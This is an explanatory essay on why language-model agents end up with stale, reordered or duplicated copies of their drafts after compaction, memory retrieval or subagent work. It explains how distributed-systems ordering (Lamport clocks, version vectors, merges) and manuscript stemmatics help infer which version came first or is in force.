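# How language models should reason about stale, reordered, or duplicated copies of their own earlier work

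## How does a model come to see old, reordered or repeated copies of its own work?

A large language model takes in text and produces more text. Its input at each step is called the *context*, which can include instructions, user messages, the model's own earlier replies, file contents, search results, and anything else the surrounding software puts there. The maximum length of the context is called the *context window*. The model has general knowledge from training, but the context is its only record of the current task. It retains nothing from the work after a reply ends, so the next reply starts from whatever text the model receives next.

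On a long job, the text in front of the model fills up with copies. A *copy* is any text there that records earlier work or an earlier observation, such as a draft, a note, a file as it stood when the model read it, or a message that some task is complete. Some copies are out of date, some appear in the wrong order, some appear twice, and few of them carry a date. A model that finds two old drafts has only the drafts to show which came second, whereas a human writer can often remember.

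Copies accumulate fastest in *agents*, which Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines as language models using tools in a loop. A *tool call* is a structured request that the model writes, for example to read a file or run a command. The *harness*, the software around the model, carries out the request and adds the result to the next context. In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) trace a short session of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks for a fix to an error in main.py. The model requests the file, and the harness puts its contents into the context. The model writes a patch for line 42 and then runs the tests. The test output is so long that the harness has to shorten the history before continuing.

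After the patch, the full contents of main.py in the context are out of date. This does no harm while everything is in order, because the model can read the contents, then the patch, and combine them. If the order is lost, the model has to work out whether the contents come from before or after the patch.

Many agents also use subagents and a memory store. A *subagent* is a separate run of a model that does part of a task and reports back to a main agent. The report is usually a summary. Anthropic mentions summaries of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for work that may have taken tens of thousands. A *memory store* keeps notes or facts outside the context. In Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the store is a directory of files that persist between sessions, and the model reads them when it needs them.

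Harnesses often keep a full log as well. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a session as an append-only log of everything that happened, and one of its headings is "The session is not Claude's context window." The true order is therefore often recorded, but it helps the model only if the harness puts it into the context.

### Stale, reordered, duplicate

A copy is *stale* when it no longer matches the current version of its *source*. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a shop's settings file and finds that free shipping starts at 100. Someone then lowers the threshold in the file to 50, but the agent still says that an order of 60 doesn't qualify. The source here is the settings file, and the agent is answering from a snapshot taken before the change.

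Copies are *reordered* when they appear in a different order from the one they were created in. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for agents with subagents, includes a negotiation over a shopping cart in which an old offer arrives after the agent has saved a new agreement at $42.

A *duplicate* is a second appearance of the same copy or a second execution of the same action, so two identical messages may represent one action or two. In another test by Zeng and colleagues, the main agent receives the same completion message again after it has already incorporated the finished work.

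### How the order gets lost

The most common cause is probably the harness, which has to keep the context below its limit. The milder way to do this is to delete old tool results. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a version that, by default, starts once the context passes 100,000 tokens. It keeps the three most recent tool uses and replaces older results with a placeholder, but leaves the tool calls in place. An agent that saves a draft to a file typically writes the whole draft into the tool call. Clearing old results therefore leaves the draft in the context but removes the result that shows whether the save succeeded.

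The more drastic method is *compaction*, in which the model writes a summary and the harness replaces the history with it. Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenCode all do this, according to Tirmazi and colleagues, and each later compaction works on text that already contains the previous summary. OpenAI's *Compaction* describes a version that runs on the provider's servers. The method doesn't require a summary to keep dates. The default instructions in Anthropic's *Context editing* tell the model to include the task, the current state, discoveries, next steps and the user's preferences. They also cover completed work, to prevent repeats, but not when anything happened or which version replaced which.

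Compaction can also produce a context whose parts describe different moments. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* documents one mode that summarizes only the older turns and keeps the recent ones word for word, and another that lets the agent keep working while the summary is being prepared. In both modes, the summary appears above turns newer than those it covers, so a line such as "next step: publish" can sit above a message showing that the publishing is done.

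The main reasons not to go back to the full log each time are money and time. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that using Claude Fable 5 to write a fresh 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token history would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes of writing for a single query.

How much harm compaction does depends a lot on where the work is stored. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, interrupted a successful run of each, had a model cut the history to about a tenth of its length, and let the agent continue from there. Averaged over twelve summarising models, the agent finished 56.7% of the tasks. This is a harsh test, since the agent got only as many further steps as the original run had needed, and one detour could make it fail. Among failed runs, the rate of repeating finished work was 18.2 percentage points higher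 when the summary had left out something critical. Other summaries kept the findings but presented tentative evidence as settled, so the agent lost the information about how certain those findings were.

Performance on search tasks fell from 52.9% to 34.6% as the interruption came later, while performance on coding tasks rose from 64.0% to 86.1%. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the fact that code stays in the repository, where the agent can look at it again, while search findings exist mainly in the context. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, reach a similar view from longer tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored almost the same whether the harness compacted at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. But one set of tasks came with three rules against cheating that appeared only in the opening message. On average, the first summary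 dropped about one of the three, and about two were gone by the tenth compaction. Neither group studied a model's drafts separately, but these results suggest that an agent can usually recover a draft it saved to a file, and may not be able to recover the fact that the user rejected it unless someone wrote that down too.

Memory stores lose order in a different way. Many of them find stored text by *similarity*. Software turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with related content get nearby numbers, and returns the ones closest to the question, regardless of when they were written. In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) stored successive versions of real facts, such as which team a cyclist rides for, and asked for the current value. A similarity search over the whole store put an outdated version first for 53% of the questions. The store recorded the year of every statement, but the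 search didn't use it. When Murshed picked the later of the two closest results, the current value came first 92.5% of the time.

Similarity can't even show whether a second text repeats the first or replaces it. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) gives the example of "the timeout is 1800 seconds" and "the timeout is 3600 seconds", which differ by one number. On a scale where 1 means identical, statements that contradicted an earlier one had an average similarity to it of 0.812, compared with 0.800 for restatements. That comes from only 54 pairs, but it makes sense because swapping a number changes less text than rewording a sentence. Both studies used short facts. Drafts are longer and differ in more places, so the exact rates won't transfer, but I expect two drafts of one note to score just as high on similarity.

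Subagents working in parallel report whenever they finish, and each report describes the project as it was when that subagent looked. In a case from Zeng and colleagues, one subagent reports that all tests pass, and then another subagent's cleanup changes the code. The test report arrived in order and was correct at the time, but it no longer covers the current code, and no message flags it as outdated.

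A model can also see old copies of its work when a session resumes. Anthropic, as quoted by VentureBeat, describes the basic problem of long jobs as one where "each new session begins with no memory of what came before", so the harness has to supply the past from notes or a log. In the system Anthropic describes, a harness that replaces a crashed one fetches the log and resumes from the last event. It can also retrieve a slice of the log, such as the events just before a particular action. That old slice can land at the end of the context, where the newest text normally goes, without being marked as old. Similar failures occur in ordinary use, though their causes are often unclear. In a forum thread titled *Losing context and overwriting files with stale state*, a user of a November 2025 version of the code editor Cursor reported that recent conversation went missing and that the program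 then overwrote files with older contents. The user suspected a failed message but couldn't reproduce the fault, so the thread doesn't establish the cause.

Users also bring in old copies. A user might paste last week's draft into the chat and ask for one more change, so the latest message contains text older than the rest of the conversation. If they fixed a sentence before pasting it, the text is no longer entirely the model's own.

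Files can also change without the agent's knowledge, when a colleague, a second agent or an outside program edits them. Liu and colleagues stress that a tool result is a snapshot, and that harnesses give the model little warning when its source changes. Their software, Concord, repairs such snapshots, but not the summaries and plans that the model has already based on them.

### Newest, derived, in force

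Asking which of two versions is "the latest" can mean asking which is newer, which was made from the other, or which is in force now (the *current version*). In a tidy project, where each draft improves on the one before and the last one is sent out, all three questions have the same answer, so nobody notices the difference.

When someone reverts a change, the newest copy in an agent's context can be out of date while an older one is correct. Suppose an agent reads a settings file that gives a timeout of 30 seconds. A developer changes the value to 60, and the agent reads the file again. The change causes problems, so the developer restores the 30 while the agent is busy elsewhere. The context now holds two copies. The one with 60 is newer and derives from the one with 30, but the older copy matches the file. That copy was stale while the value was 60 and became correct again without being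 edited. Murshed allows for this in scoring: when a value goes from A to B and back to A, an answer of A counts as current whichever of the two A statements it came from. The test of Concord also uses a temporary change, altering a file just long enough for the agent to read it.

The newest draft may be one that the user rejected, so it was never in force. An author may also go back and rework the first draft, so that the third draft derives from the first, not the second. Sometimes neither of two versions derives from the other, because two writers worked without seeing each other's text. A copy's *provenance* is who or what made it, and from which earlier version. Provenance can be clear even when it is unclear whether the copy is in force.

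### Two release notes and a repeated message

Suppose an agent has been preparing a software release, and the harness has just shortened its history. Release note A gives the program's timeout, the time it waits for an answer before giving up, as 30 seconds. Release note B gives it as 60 seconds. The message "release announced" appears twice. None of the four carries a time. Quite different histories could have left exactly this behind:

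| What happened | Newer of the two notes | Derivation | Note in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote A and corrected it to B | B | B from A | B |
| The agent wrote B and corrected it to A | A | A from B | A |
| The agent wrote A and changed it to B, and the user then had the change undone | B | B from A | A |
| Two subagents each wrote a note from the same brief, and the main agent published one | Either | Neither from the other | Whichever went out |

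The first and third rows differ only in the last column. Even if an agent recovered the order of A and B and knew that B was an edit of A, it would still not know which timeout to report to a user.

The repeated message could also have come about in several ways. The agent may have sent one announcement, which the summary mentions and which also appears in a recent turn that the harness kept word for word. It may have announced note A and later, on purpose, announced the corrected note B. Or it may have sent the same announcement twice by accident. Anthropic documents one way this can happen. If its client software starts a compaction while a tool call is still waiting for its result, the software removes the call from the history before the model writes the summary, and the model issues the call again afterwards if it still seems necessary. Customers then get two emails if the first call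 had already gone through.

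## What do "earlier" and "later" mean without a shared clock?

Engineers met this problem long before language models existed, in networks where several computers keep copies of the same data. Clocks on different machines disagree, so engineers order events by which could have influenced which, rather than by when they happened. Lamport's 1978 paper *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* gave the definition of this ordering that later work builds on.

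### Happened-before

Lamport describes a system as a set of *processes*, each of which is a sequence of events. Processes affect each other by sending messages. In an agent system, the user, the main agent and each subagent can count as processes. Writing a draft is an event, and a brief or a report is a message. Three rules define when event a *happened before* event b, written a → b:

1. If a and b belong to the same process and a comes first, then a → b.
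2. If a is the sending of a message and b is the receipt of that message, then a → b.
3. If a → b and b → c, then a → c.

Events a and b are *concurrent* if neither a → b nor b → a holds, even if they happen at different times. Work that two subagents do an hour apart is concurrent as long as nothing passed from one to the other. If a → b does hold, it means only that a could have influenced b. When an agent discards a draft and starts again from a blank page, the first draft happened before the second even if it had no influence on it.

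Happened-before is a *partial order* because some pairs of events have no order. A *total order*, like that of the whole numbers, ranks every pair. A model's context is a single sequence of text, so it always looks like a total order. When one subagent's report appears above another's, their positions show at most the order in which the harness inserted them.

Agents often communicate through files instead of messages. *On the Limits of Causal Observation in Shared-Memory Systems* (2026) also counts as communication the reading of a value that another process wrote. So if one subagent saves a file and a second opens it, the save happened before everything the second subagent does next. If the second subagent never opens the file, this rule doesn't place the save before any of its work, however long ago the save was.

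One event can influence another without leaving a record in the system. In Lamport's example, a person makes a request on one computer and then telephones a friend in another city, who makes a request on a different computer. The system may rank the friend's request first, because the call took place outside it. The same thing happens when a user discusses a draft in a meeting and then pastes a revised paragraph into a new session. No method can recover that order from logged events alone. Lamport's simplest remedy is for the people involved to supply it, which here means the user says which draft the paragraph came from.

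### Lamport timestamps

Lamport also showed how to number events without real clocks. Each process keeps a counter and increases it between events. Every message carries the sender's number, and the receiver moves its own counter past that number. These numbers, called *Lamport timestamps*, guarantee that if a → b, then a has the smaller number.

The reverse doesn't hold, because an event can have a smaller number than another without having influenced it. Suppose a main agent sends a brief to subagents P and Q in an event numbered 1, and both receive it at 2. P rewrites the introduction at 3. Q runs the tests at 3 and fixes a bug at 4. P's rewrite has a smaller number than Q's fix, but neither influenced the other because P and Q never exchanged anything.

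No way of assigning each event a single number can match happened-before exactly in this case. Concurrent events would have to share a number, and Q's tests and Q's fix are both concurrent with P's rewrite, so all three would get the same number. But the tests happened before the fix, so they need different numbers.

Q's fix has the larger number, so we can still rule out that it influenced P's rewrite. With a fixed ranking of the processes to break ties, the numbers also give a total order. Lamport used this order to let computers take turns with a shared resource, which works because they all arrive at the same order. He called it "somewhat arbitrary", since another valid set of counters would give a different order. Draft labels can have the same weakness. If several subagents draw draft numbers from one counter, "draft 7" may contain nothing from "draft 6".

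### Vector clocks

A *vector clock* has one counter for each process. Baquero and Preguiça derive it from a simpler idea in *Why Logical Clocks are Easy*. Each event has a name, such as q3 for process Q's third event, and a list containing itself and every event that could have influenced it. One event happened before another exactly when the second event's list contains everything in the first event's list and more. The lists get long, but any list that contains q3 also contains q1 and q2, so it's enough to keep the highest number for each process.

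The vector entries are in the order main agent, P, Q. P's rewrite has the vector (1,2,0), which counts one event by the main agent and two by P (the receipt and the rewrite). Q's fix has (1,0,3). One vector precedes another if none of its entries is larger and at least one is smaller. P's rewrite has the larger second entry and Q's fix has the larger third, so the two are concurrent, which the timestamps 3 and 4 couldn't show. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) puts vector clocks on the messages between language-model agents so that software can check what each agent could have known when it acted.

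For drafts and files, it's often enough to count edits. Parker, Popek and colleagues (1983), in *Detection of Mutual Inconsistency in Distributed Systems*, proposed this for files with copies on several computers, under the name *version vector*. Whoever edits the file adds one to their own entry. Suppose X and Y are working on a short release note:

| Version | Timeout | Support ends | Edits by (X, Y) |
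|---|---|---|---|
| X writes the note | 30 seconds | May | (1,0) |
| Y edits that copy | 60 seconds | May | (1,1) |
| X edits the first note without seeing Y's change | 30 seconds | June | (2,0) |
| X merges the two | 60 seconds | June | (3,1) |

One version *dominates* another if it is at least as large in every entry and the two differ. Neither (1,1) nor (2,0) dominates the other, because each is larger in one entry. They are *concurrent versions*, meaning neither writer knew of the other's change. To merge them, X takes the larger number in each entry, which gives (2,1), and then adds one to its own entry for the merge itself. The result, (3,1), dominates all the earlier notes, so a reader who later finds an old copy can tell from its numbers that it is old. Without the extra one, X and Y could each merge the notes in their own way and label two different texts (2,1). Adding it makes X's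 merge (3,1) and Y's (2,2), so a reader can detect the new conflict.

If X then restores the 30 seconds, that edit creates version (4,1). It has the same text as (2,0), but it's the newest version in the history. Two copies can also match while their histories conflict. Parker and colleagues describe a bank account holding $20 million that two disconnected computers each reduce to zero. The copies agree, but if each reduction was a withdrawal, $40 million has left the bank. Similarly, two copies of the message "release announced" could record one announcement or two.

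Almeida, Baquero and Fonte (2002) point out in *Version stamps* that version vectors only work if every holder of a copy has a unique identity. Two subagents running the same model therefore need separate counters. If they shared one, two different edits of the same note would get the same label and look like a single version.

Most contexts contain no such counters, so a model usually can't do this arithmetic. It can still ask the underlying question of what the writer of a given version had seen.

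### Branches and three-way merges

A version history is a straight line as long as every edit starts from the latest version. When two edits start from the same version, the history splits into branches, and a merge joins them again. The last version the branches share is their *common ancestor*. X's first note is the common ancestor of the two concurrent release notes.

A *three-way merge* compares each branch with that ancestor. If only one branch changed something, the merge takes the change. If both changed the same place in different ways, someone has to settle the conflict. The best-known program for this is diff3, which Randy Smith wrote in 1988. The version control system Git stores complete snapshots, not changes. *Merging with diff3* (2017) explains that Git can reconstruct the changes by comparing both versions with the last one they shared.

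For the release note, the comparison shows that Y changed only the timeout and X changed only the date, so both changes go in. Without the ancestor, we would see only that Y has a timeout of 60 and a May date, while X has 30 and June. We couldn't tell whether Y had raised the timeout or X had lowered it. An out-of-date draft can therefore be worth keeping in the context, because it may be the only way to tell who changed what.

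Two branches can have two equally good common ancestors when each has merged an earlier version of the other, according to Greaves and Hamano in *git merge base*. Versions of a prose draft are also hard to line up, because plain text has no fixed reference points and people commonly move passages as well as add and delete them (Khanna, Kunal and Pierce, 2007). A line-by-line merge may have little to match in a heavily rewritten draft.

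A merge without conflicts can still be wrong. *CoAgent* (2026) warns that code merged line by line may not compile, let alone preserve what each agent intended. Merged text can also contradict itself. If Y raises the timeout to 60 seconds while X adds a sentence at the end saying that requests fail after half a minute, diff3 can combine the two edits without reporting a conflict. A language model that rereads the whole note might notice the contradiction.

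Conflicts can also occur between files. Parker and colleagues describe two writers who both read files f and g. One then changes f and the other changes g. Neither file has concurrent versions, but each change is based on an old copy of the other file. So giving each agent its own files to edit doesn't remove the problem. In an example from *CoAgent*, one agent repairs existing services while another only creates new ones, but the second reads a faulty setting before the first has finished repairing it.

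### How last-write-wins loses a change

Many systems follow *last-write-wins* instead of merging. They keep whichever version arrived last or has the latest timestamp, and discard the rest. Suppose Y saves the corrected timeout at 10:00 and X saves the new date at 10:05. The system keeps X's note, so the timeout goes back to 30 seconds, even though Y's correction was valid and X never objected to it. If they had saved in the opposite order, the new date would have been lost instead. *Semantic Conflict Model for Collaborative Data Structures* (2026) calls this the lost update problem and says that designers have traditionally ignored it to keep the interface simple.

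The losses can be large. In Aphyr's 2013 test, *Jepsen Riak*, several clients added 2,000 numbers to one list in the database Riak. The database confirmed every write, but the final list had only 566 numbers, although all the machines were connected and working. Clients kept reading the same list, adding their own numbers, and overwriting each other's changes. When the test merged conflicting lists instead, all 2,000 numbers survived, even with a break in the network.

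According to Aphyr, last-write-wins is safe when a write means "I know the full correct state of this object at this time" but unsafe when it means "I am changing something I read earlier". This helps explain why taking the later of two statements worked so well in Murshed's test with dated facts, where each statement gave the complete current value. Last-write-wins is also safe for a fresh reading of a settings file, but almost never for an edit to a draft. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes the same danger in memory that several language-model agents share, and its design keeps both alternatives when the choice is close.

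### Why dates can mislead

Timestamps can put events in the wrong order because a computer's clock can be wrong or even run backwards. Aphyr's *The trouble with timestamps* lists faulty hardware, virtual machines, bad settings and sudden corrections among the causes. In one of its examples, process A writes a value at time 2. Process B reads it and writes a new value, but B's clock is behind and stamps the write with time 1. Under last-write-wins, the database keeps A's value and permanently discards B's, even though B's write must have come later, since B had already read A's value.

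Copying can make timestamps misleading even when the clocks are right. A file's modification date often becomes the date someone copied or downloaded it, so last month's draft can carry today's date. A draft that a user pastes into a chat gets the time of the message.

Messages can also arrive in a different order from the one in which they were written. Lamport describes a process that sends a request to a scheduler and then messages a second process, which sends its own request. The second request may reach the scheduler first. A harness that timestamps subagents' reports on arrival can get their order wrong in the same way.

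Even perfect clocks wouldn't be enough, because time puts all events in order, including unrelated ones, as Baquero and Preguiça note. The times 10:00 and 10:05 in the release-note example may both be exact, but they don't show whether X had seen Y's correction. Preferring the version with the most edits doesn't help either. Jepsen's *Aerospike 3.99.0.3* reports that choosing by latest local timestamp and choosing by most updates can both keep old data and discard new data.

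### When neither version is newer

If one version is based on the other, it is useful to know which is newer, although the newer one may not be the version that currently applies. If the two are concurrent, meaning neither is based on the other, a later date is not a reason to prefer one. A model should usually merge them, because picking the later one discards work in the other.

Amazon built a storage system around this idea. *Amazon's Dynamo* (2007) gives the example of a customer who adds an item to an old copy of a shopping cart because the latest copy is unavailable. The addition still counts, but the old cart plus one item must not replace the latest cart. The system automatically drops a version only when its vector clock shows that another version descends from it, and passes concurrent versions to the application to merge. Deleted items can reappear after a merge, because a simple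 union of two carts can't distinguish whether an item found in only one cart was added there or removed from the other. Parker and colleagues avoid this for mailboxes by also tracking deletions.

Merging has limits. If a user asked for two alternative headlines, the two are concurrent, but the user wants to choose one, not have them merged. A merge also can't unsend an email. And if two subagents working from the same brief recorded a program's timeout as 30 seconds and 60 seconds, a merge can combine the rest of their notes, but someone has to check the program to find the actual timeout.

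A model also has to distinguish concurrent versions from versions whose order it has lost. Two drafts that one agent wrote one after the other have an order, even if compaction removed every sign of it. If the second was a revision of the first, merging them as if they were concurrent could bring back sentences that the agent deleted on purpose.

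## Can the order of versions be worked out from their content?

If nothing outside two drafts records their order, an agent has to infer it from the drafts themselves. Comparing them usually shows what changed but not in which direction. Suppose one draft of a release note has "requests now fail after 30 seconds" and the other has "requests fail after 30 seconds". Someone either added "now" or deleted it, and both edits are common.

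Marmerola, Oikawa and colleagues (2016), in *On the Reconstruction of Text Phylogeny Trees*, describe ordering versions of a text as a problem of symmetry. Software can measure the distance between two texts, for instance by counting the words someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. But writers add and remove sentences, make and correct spelling mistakes, and swap synonyms either way, so the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A and doesn't show which came first. Photographs are easier to order, because a cropped picture probably comes from the uncropped one.

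### Relatives first, direction second

A *text phylogeny* is a family tree of related texts, like the trees biologists draw for species. To build one, Marmerola and colleagues first measure the distance between every pair of texts and join all the texts into the tree with the smallest total length. A line in this tree means that two texts are probably parent and child, but it doesn't show which is which. They then choose one text as the *root*, or original, and point every line away from it.

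Their simplest rule for finding the root is to add up each text's distances to all the others and choose the text with the smallest total. This makes sense if several people copied and changed the original, which puts it near the middle of the tree. It fails if each draft revises the one before. With five drafts, each one unit from the next, the first draft has a total of 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 and the third has 2 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 6, so the rule picks the third. With only two drafts the totals are always equal, and the method picks one at random.

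Marmerola and colleagues tested the method on sets of 10 to 50 texts. The sets came from two collections, one of news articles that a program had altered step by step and one of Wikipedia page histories. The researchers also tried *classifiers*, programs that learn from other sets of texts what an original looks like.

| Texts | Correct links, ignoring direction | Success at finding the original: smallest total | Success at finding the original: classifier |
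|---|---|---|---|
| News articles altered by a program | 94–98% | about 30% | over 96% |
| Wikipedia histories | about 88% | under 1% | 39–55% |

The smallest-total rule did much worse than random guessing, which would find the original among ten Wikipedia versions 10% of the time. Most of the shorter histories were straight lines with the original at one end, whereas the rule picks a version from the middle.

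The classifier's 96% on news articles is weak evidence, because people had written the originals and a program had made all the changes, so it only had to recognise which text a person wrote. The Wikipedia figure is more useful here. Marmerola and colleagues note that the first version of an article is generally shorter and has less content, which is a pattern a classifier can learn. The direction was therefore inferred from how articles usually develop, not from the distances between the texts. A language model knows a lot about how texts usually develop, but an agent that keeps trimming its notes to fit a limit won't follow the Wikipedia pattern.

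Links between drafts can help an agent work out their order even when the links don't show which draft came first. Five drafts could come in 120 different orders. If the agent knows that each draft revised the one before, and the links form the chain A–B–C–D–E, only two orders remain, A to E and E to A. One reliable fact about which of two drafts came first then determines the whole order.

When an editor restores an old version of a text, the content can't show that the restored copy is the newest, because the two copies are identical. Marmerola and colleagues handled such reversions in Wikipedia histories by dropping the duplicate and attaching the next revision to the older copy.

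### What shared mistakes show

Scholars who study manuscripts have long worked on a similar problem. A scribe copies the mistakes in a manuscript and adds new ones, so copies of the same version share its peculiarities (Howe and Windram, 2011, *Phylomemetics*). Scholars use the *common-errors method* to group surviving copies by the changes they share, and they draw the result as a family tree, called a *stemma*. Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau (2025), in *On the Transmission of Texts*, call these shared changes *common innovations* because some were deliberate.

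Suppose an agent has four copies of a release note. K and L contain a sentence about backups and spell the product's name correctly. M and N lack the sentence and share an odd misspelling. If the omission and the misspelling are errors, M and N probably descend from a copy that already had both. K and L need not be closely related, because each could have kept the original text. But perhaps the first version lacked the sentence and had the misspelling, and someone later corrected the name and added the sentence. Then K and L share the later changes, and M and N just kept the original text.

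The same evidence fits both histories, so someone has to judge which text is original. Jurczak (2026), in *Testing stemmata against the evidence*, points out that in general shared readings fix only an unrooted tree. For the medieval poem *Lai de l'Ombre*, the tree was stable, but its root depended on which readings the editor took to be original. Jurczak also checked a published stemma of 54 manuscripts of a saint's life. Six of the editor's twelve groups appeared almost every time the software repeated the analysis on random samples of the evidence. The top group, with 29 manuscripts, had no reading that all its members shared and all the other manuscripts lacked. This is weak evidence against so large a group, since a reading is ruled out if even one member lacks it, but it means the editor inferred the group from something else.

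Some shared changes are also better evidence than others. *Stemma* (2026), which borrows the method to trace which language models derive from which, notes that a variant is weak evidence if people could easily have produced it independently. This is a serious problem for a model's drafts, because two subagents running the same model on the same brief may choose the same phrase without seeing each other's text. An odd shared misspelling would be much better evidence, but models rarely make them. Most differences between a model's drafts are also deliberate, which makes it harder to identify one of two wordings as the error.

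### Copies with several sources

The common-errors method assumes that each copy has one parent. This assumption fails when a scribe used more than one manuscript, which scholars call *contamination*. Howe and Windram distinguish scribes who switched from one source to another partway through from those who used several at once and made a patchwork. To find a switch, researchers can build a separate tree for each part of the text and look for copies whose position changes from tree to tree. For patchworks, a network in which branches rejoin may work better than a tree. These methods only partly solve the problem, and Jurczak still counts contamination among the unsolved problems.

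Agents routinely combine sources, for example when a main agent merges drafts from two subagents. This can make the order of versions harder to work out, as the four notes by X and Y in the version-vector example show. The notes gave the timeout and date as 30 seconds and May, 60 seconds and May, 30 seconds and June, and 60 seconds and June. Because all four combinations appear, no tree can explain the notes with just one change of timeout and one change of date. Jurczak's software would treat the group of notes with 60 seconds and the group with June as conflicting, and could keep only one of the two groups.

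In that example, the conflict came from a merge. But a single writer could have left the same four notes by changing the timeout to 60, then the date to June, and then the timeout back to 30. Even if we knew there had been a merge, the contents wouldn't show which note was the merged one.

Missing versions also make the order harder to work out. Camps and colleagues estimate that up to 99% of the manuscripts of medieval French chivalric tales are lost. After compaction, an agent may likewise have only two of ten drafts left. The method of Marmerola and colleagues can only link surviving texts. When they tried it on copies of the German poem *Parzival* whose common parent was missing, it identified one copy as the parent of the others. An agent could make the same mistake with two surviving drafts that both come from a lost third.

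### Dating by vocabulary

In *Dating Texts without Explicit Temporal Cues*, Kumar, Lease and colleagues (2012) tried to date texts by removing all dates and numbers and comparing the remaining words with those typical of each period. Their best model estimated the publication dates of short stories with a median error of 17 years, which is too large to put drafts written minutes apart in order.

*Temporal Sequencing of Documents* (Gervers and Tilahun, 2023) orders documents without dated examples by assuming that word use changes gradually and choosing the order in which word frequencies vary most smoothly. Gervers and Tilahun tested the method on ten documents at a time, spaced roughly 20 years apart, and measured the match with the true order on a scale where 1 is perfect. The median score was 0.66 for US presidents' annual addresses and 0.78 for English property records combined by year,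 compared with 0.24 for random orders. The median was only 0.45 for single property records, which typically had 175 words. Even a perfect score doesn't show which end of the sequence is earliest, because a sequence is equally smooth in reverse and the scoring counted both directions as correct.

Neither approach suits drafts written in one afternoon. A society's language changes over decades, but there is no reason to expect a model's general vocabulary to drift between drafts.

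### Clues to direction

General measures of similarity don't show which draft came first, so a model has to infer the order from particular details and its knowledge of how people and agents work.

| Clue | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| One copy fixes a fault in the other | Note A misnames a setting, and note B has the right name | A rewrite can bring back an old fault, or the name in A may be right for another release |
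| A copy mentions a later event | Note B reports the result of a load test | Someone may have added that one line to an old draft, or the writer may have reported a planned test as if it had happened |
| A copy answers a comment | A reviewer asks for upgrade steps, and note B has them | The writer may have included the steps without seeing the comment, or the comment may concern a third draft |
| One copy is longer | Note B has two more paragraphs | Many writers finish by cutting |
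| One copy has a later-looking label | The heading of note B says "final" | A label often stays in place when someone edits the text below it |

A reviewer's comment can be the best evidence of the order of versions. If the comment quotes a sentence that only note A contains, it came after A. If note B answers the comment, B came after the comment, and therefore after A. This chain of happened-before relations establishes the order without dates.

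If only note B mentions a test result, B was written after the test, but note A may have been too. The mention establishes their order only if there is some reason to think A was written before the test. For example, if the test showed that normal requests take 45 seconds and A still gives a timeout of 30 seconds, A was probably written before the test.

The length clue has a parallel in manuscript studies. Editors long treated the shorter of two readings as the older one because they thought scribes added more than they left out. Critics replied that scribes often skip words by accident, so the rule isn't reliable on its own.

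All these clues indicate how old the wording is. If a user restores note A after trying note B, every clue makes the restored file look old, although it is the latest version.

### Combining the clues

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine clues that point in different directions. We start with the *prior odds*, which express how likely one history is compared with another before we look at the clues. For each clue, we ask how probable it would be under each history. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the *likelihood ratio*. If the clues are independent under each history, then:

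odds after the clues = prior odds × ratio for clue 1 × ratio for clue 2

In the two release notes from earlier, A gives a timeout of 30 seconds and B gives 60. If we know that one is a revision of the other but have no reason to favour either order, the prior odds are 1 to 1. All the probabilities below are invented.

The first clue is that A has the wrong name for a setting and B has the right one. If A came first, the writer made a mistake and then fixed it, which might happen 30% of the time. If B came first, the writer replaced a correct name with a wrong one while revising, which might happen 5% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.30 / 0.05 = 6 in favour of A coming first.

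The second clue is that A has a sentence about backups and B doesn't. The probability that the writer would cut the sentence if A came first is 20%, and the probability that the writer would add it if B came first is 30%. The ratio is 0.20 / 0.30 = 2/3, which slightly favours B coming first.

Multiplying gives 1 × 6 × 2/3 = 4, so the odds are 4 to 1 that A came first, which is a probability of 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%. Whether an agent should act on that depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The 80% also applies only to which note is newer, not to which timeout is in force.

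The calculation assumed that one note revises the other. Suppose instead that two subagents may have written them separately, and that we consider all three histories equally likely at first. Say that separate writing would produce the first clue 15% of the time and the second 25% of the time. Multiplying the two probabilities under each history gives:

- A came first: 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06
- B came first: 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015
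- separate writing: 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.0375

These add up to 0.1125. Dividing each by the total gives 53% for A first, 13% for B first and 33% for separate writing. The odds between the first two are still 4 to 1, but the chance that B revises A drops from 80% to 53%, only because we allowed for a third possibility.

A worse error is to count one clue several times. Suppose the setting's name occurs in three places, wrong each time in A and right each time in B. One search-and-replace would have changed all three together, so once one of them differs, the other two are expected to differ whichever version came first. They add no evidence, and the probability stays at 80%. Treating them as three independent clues would instead give odds of 6 × 6 × 6 × 2/3 = 144 to 1, or a probability of more than 99%.

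The ratio for a second clue should compare its probabilities under each history *given the first clue*. If the second clue always accompanies the first, that ratio is 1, so the second clue adds no evidence. Jurczak acknowledges the same weakness in the manuscript software, which treats each point of difference as independent. If an editor records one rewritten sentence as several differences, the software counts it several times.

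A model that finds ten signs that version A is older should check how many separate events produced them. A restored draft is the extreme case, because the single act of restoring it explains every old feature. If it is at all plausible that A was restored, the model should include that among the histories it compares, because further signs of age can't rule it out.

### How well models do it

In *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025) tested the last step, putting items in order when their dates are known. They first checked that a model could give the correct year for each item, then shuffled the items and asked the model to put them in order.

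GPT-4.1 always ordered two twentieth-century events correctly. It ordered 45% of lists of five and 10% of lists of ten without a mistake, but never managed this for lists of twenty or more. Its answers were still close to the true order, with a few items misplaced. When sorting US presidents, it sometimes left out names on the list or added presidents who weren't there.

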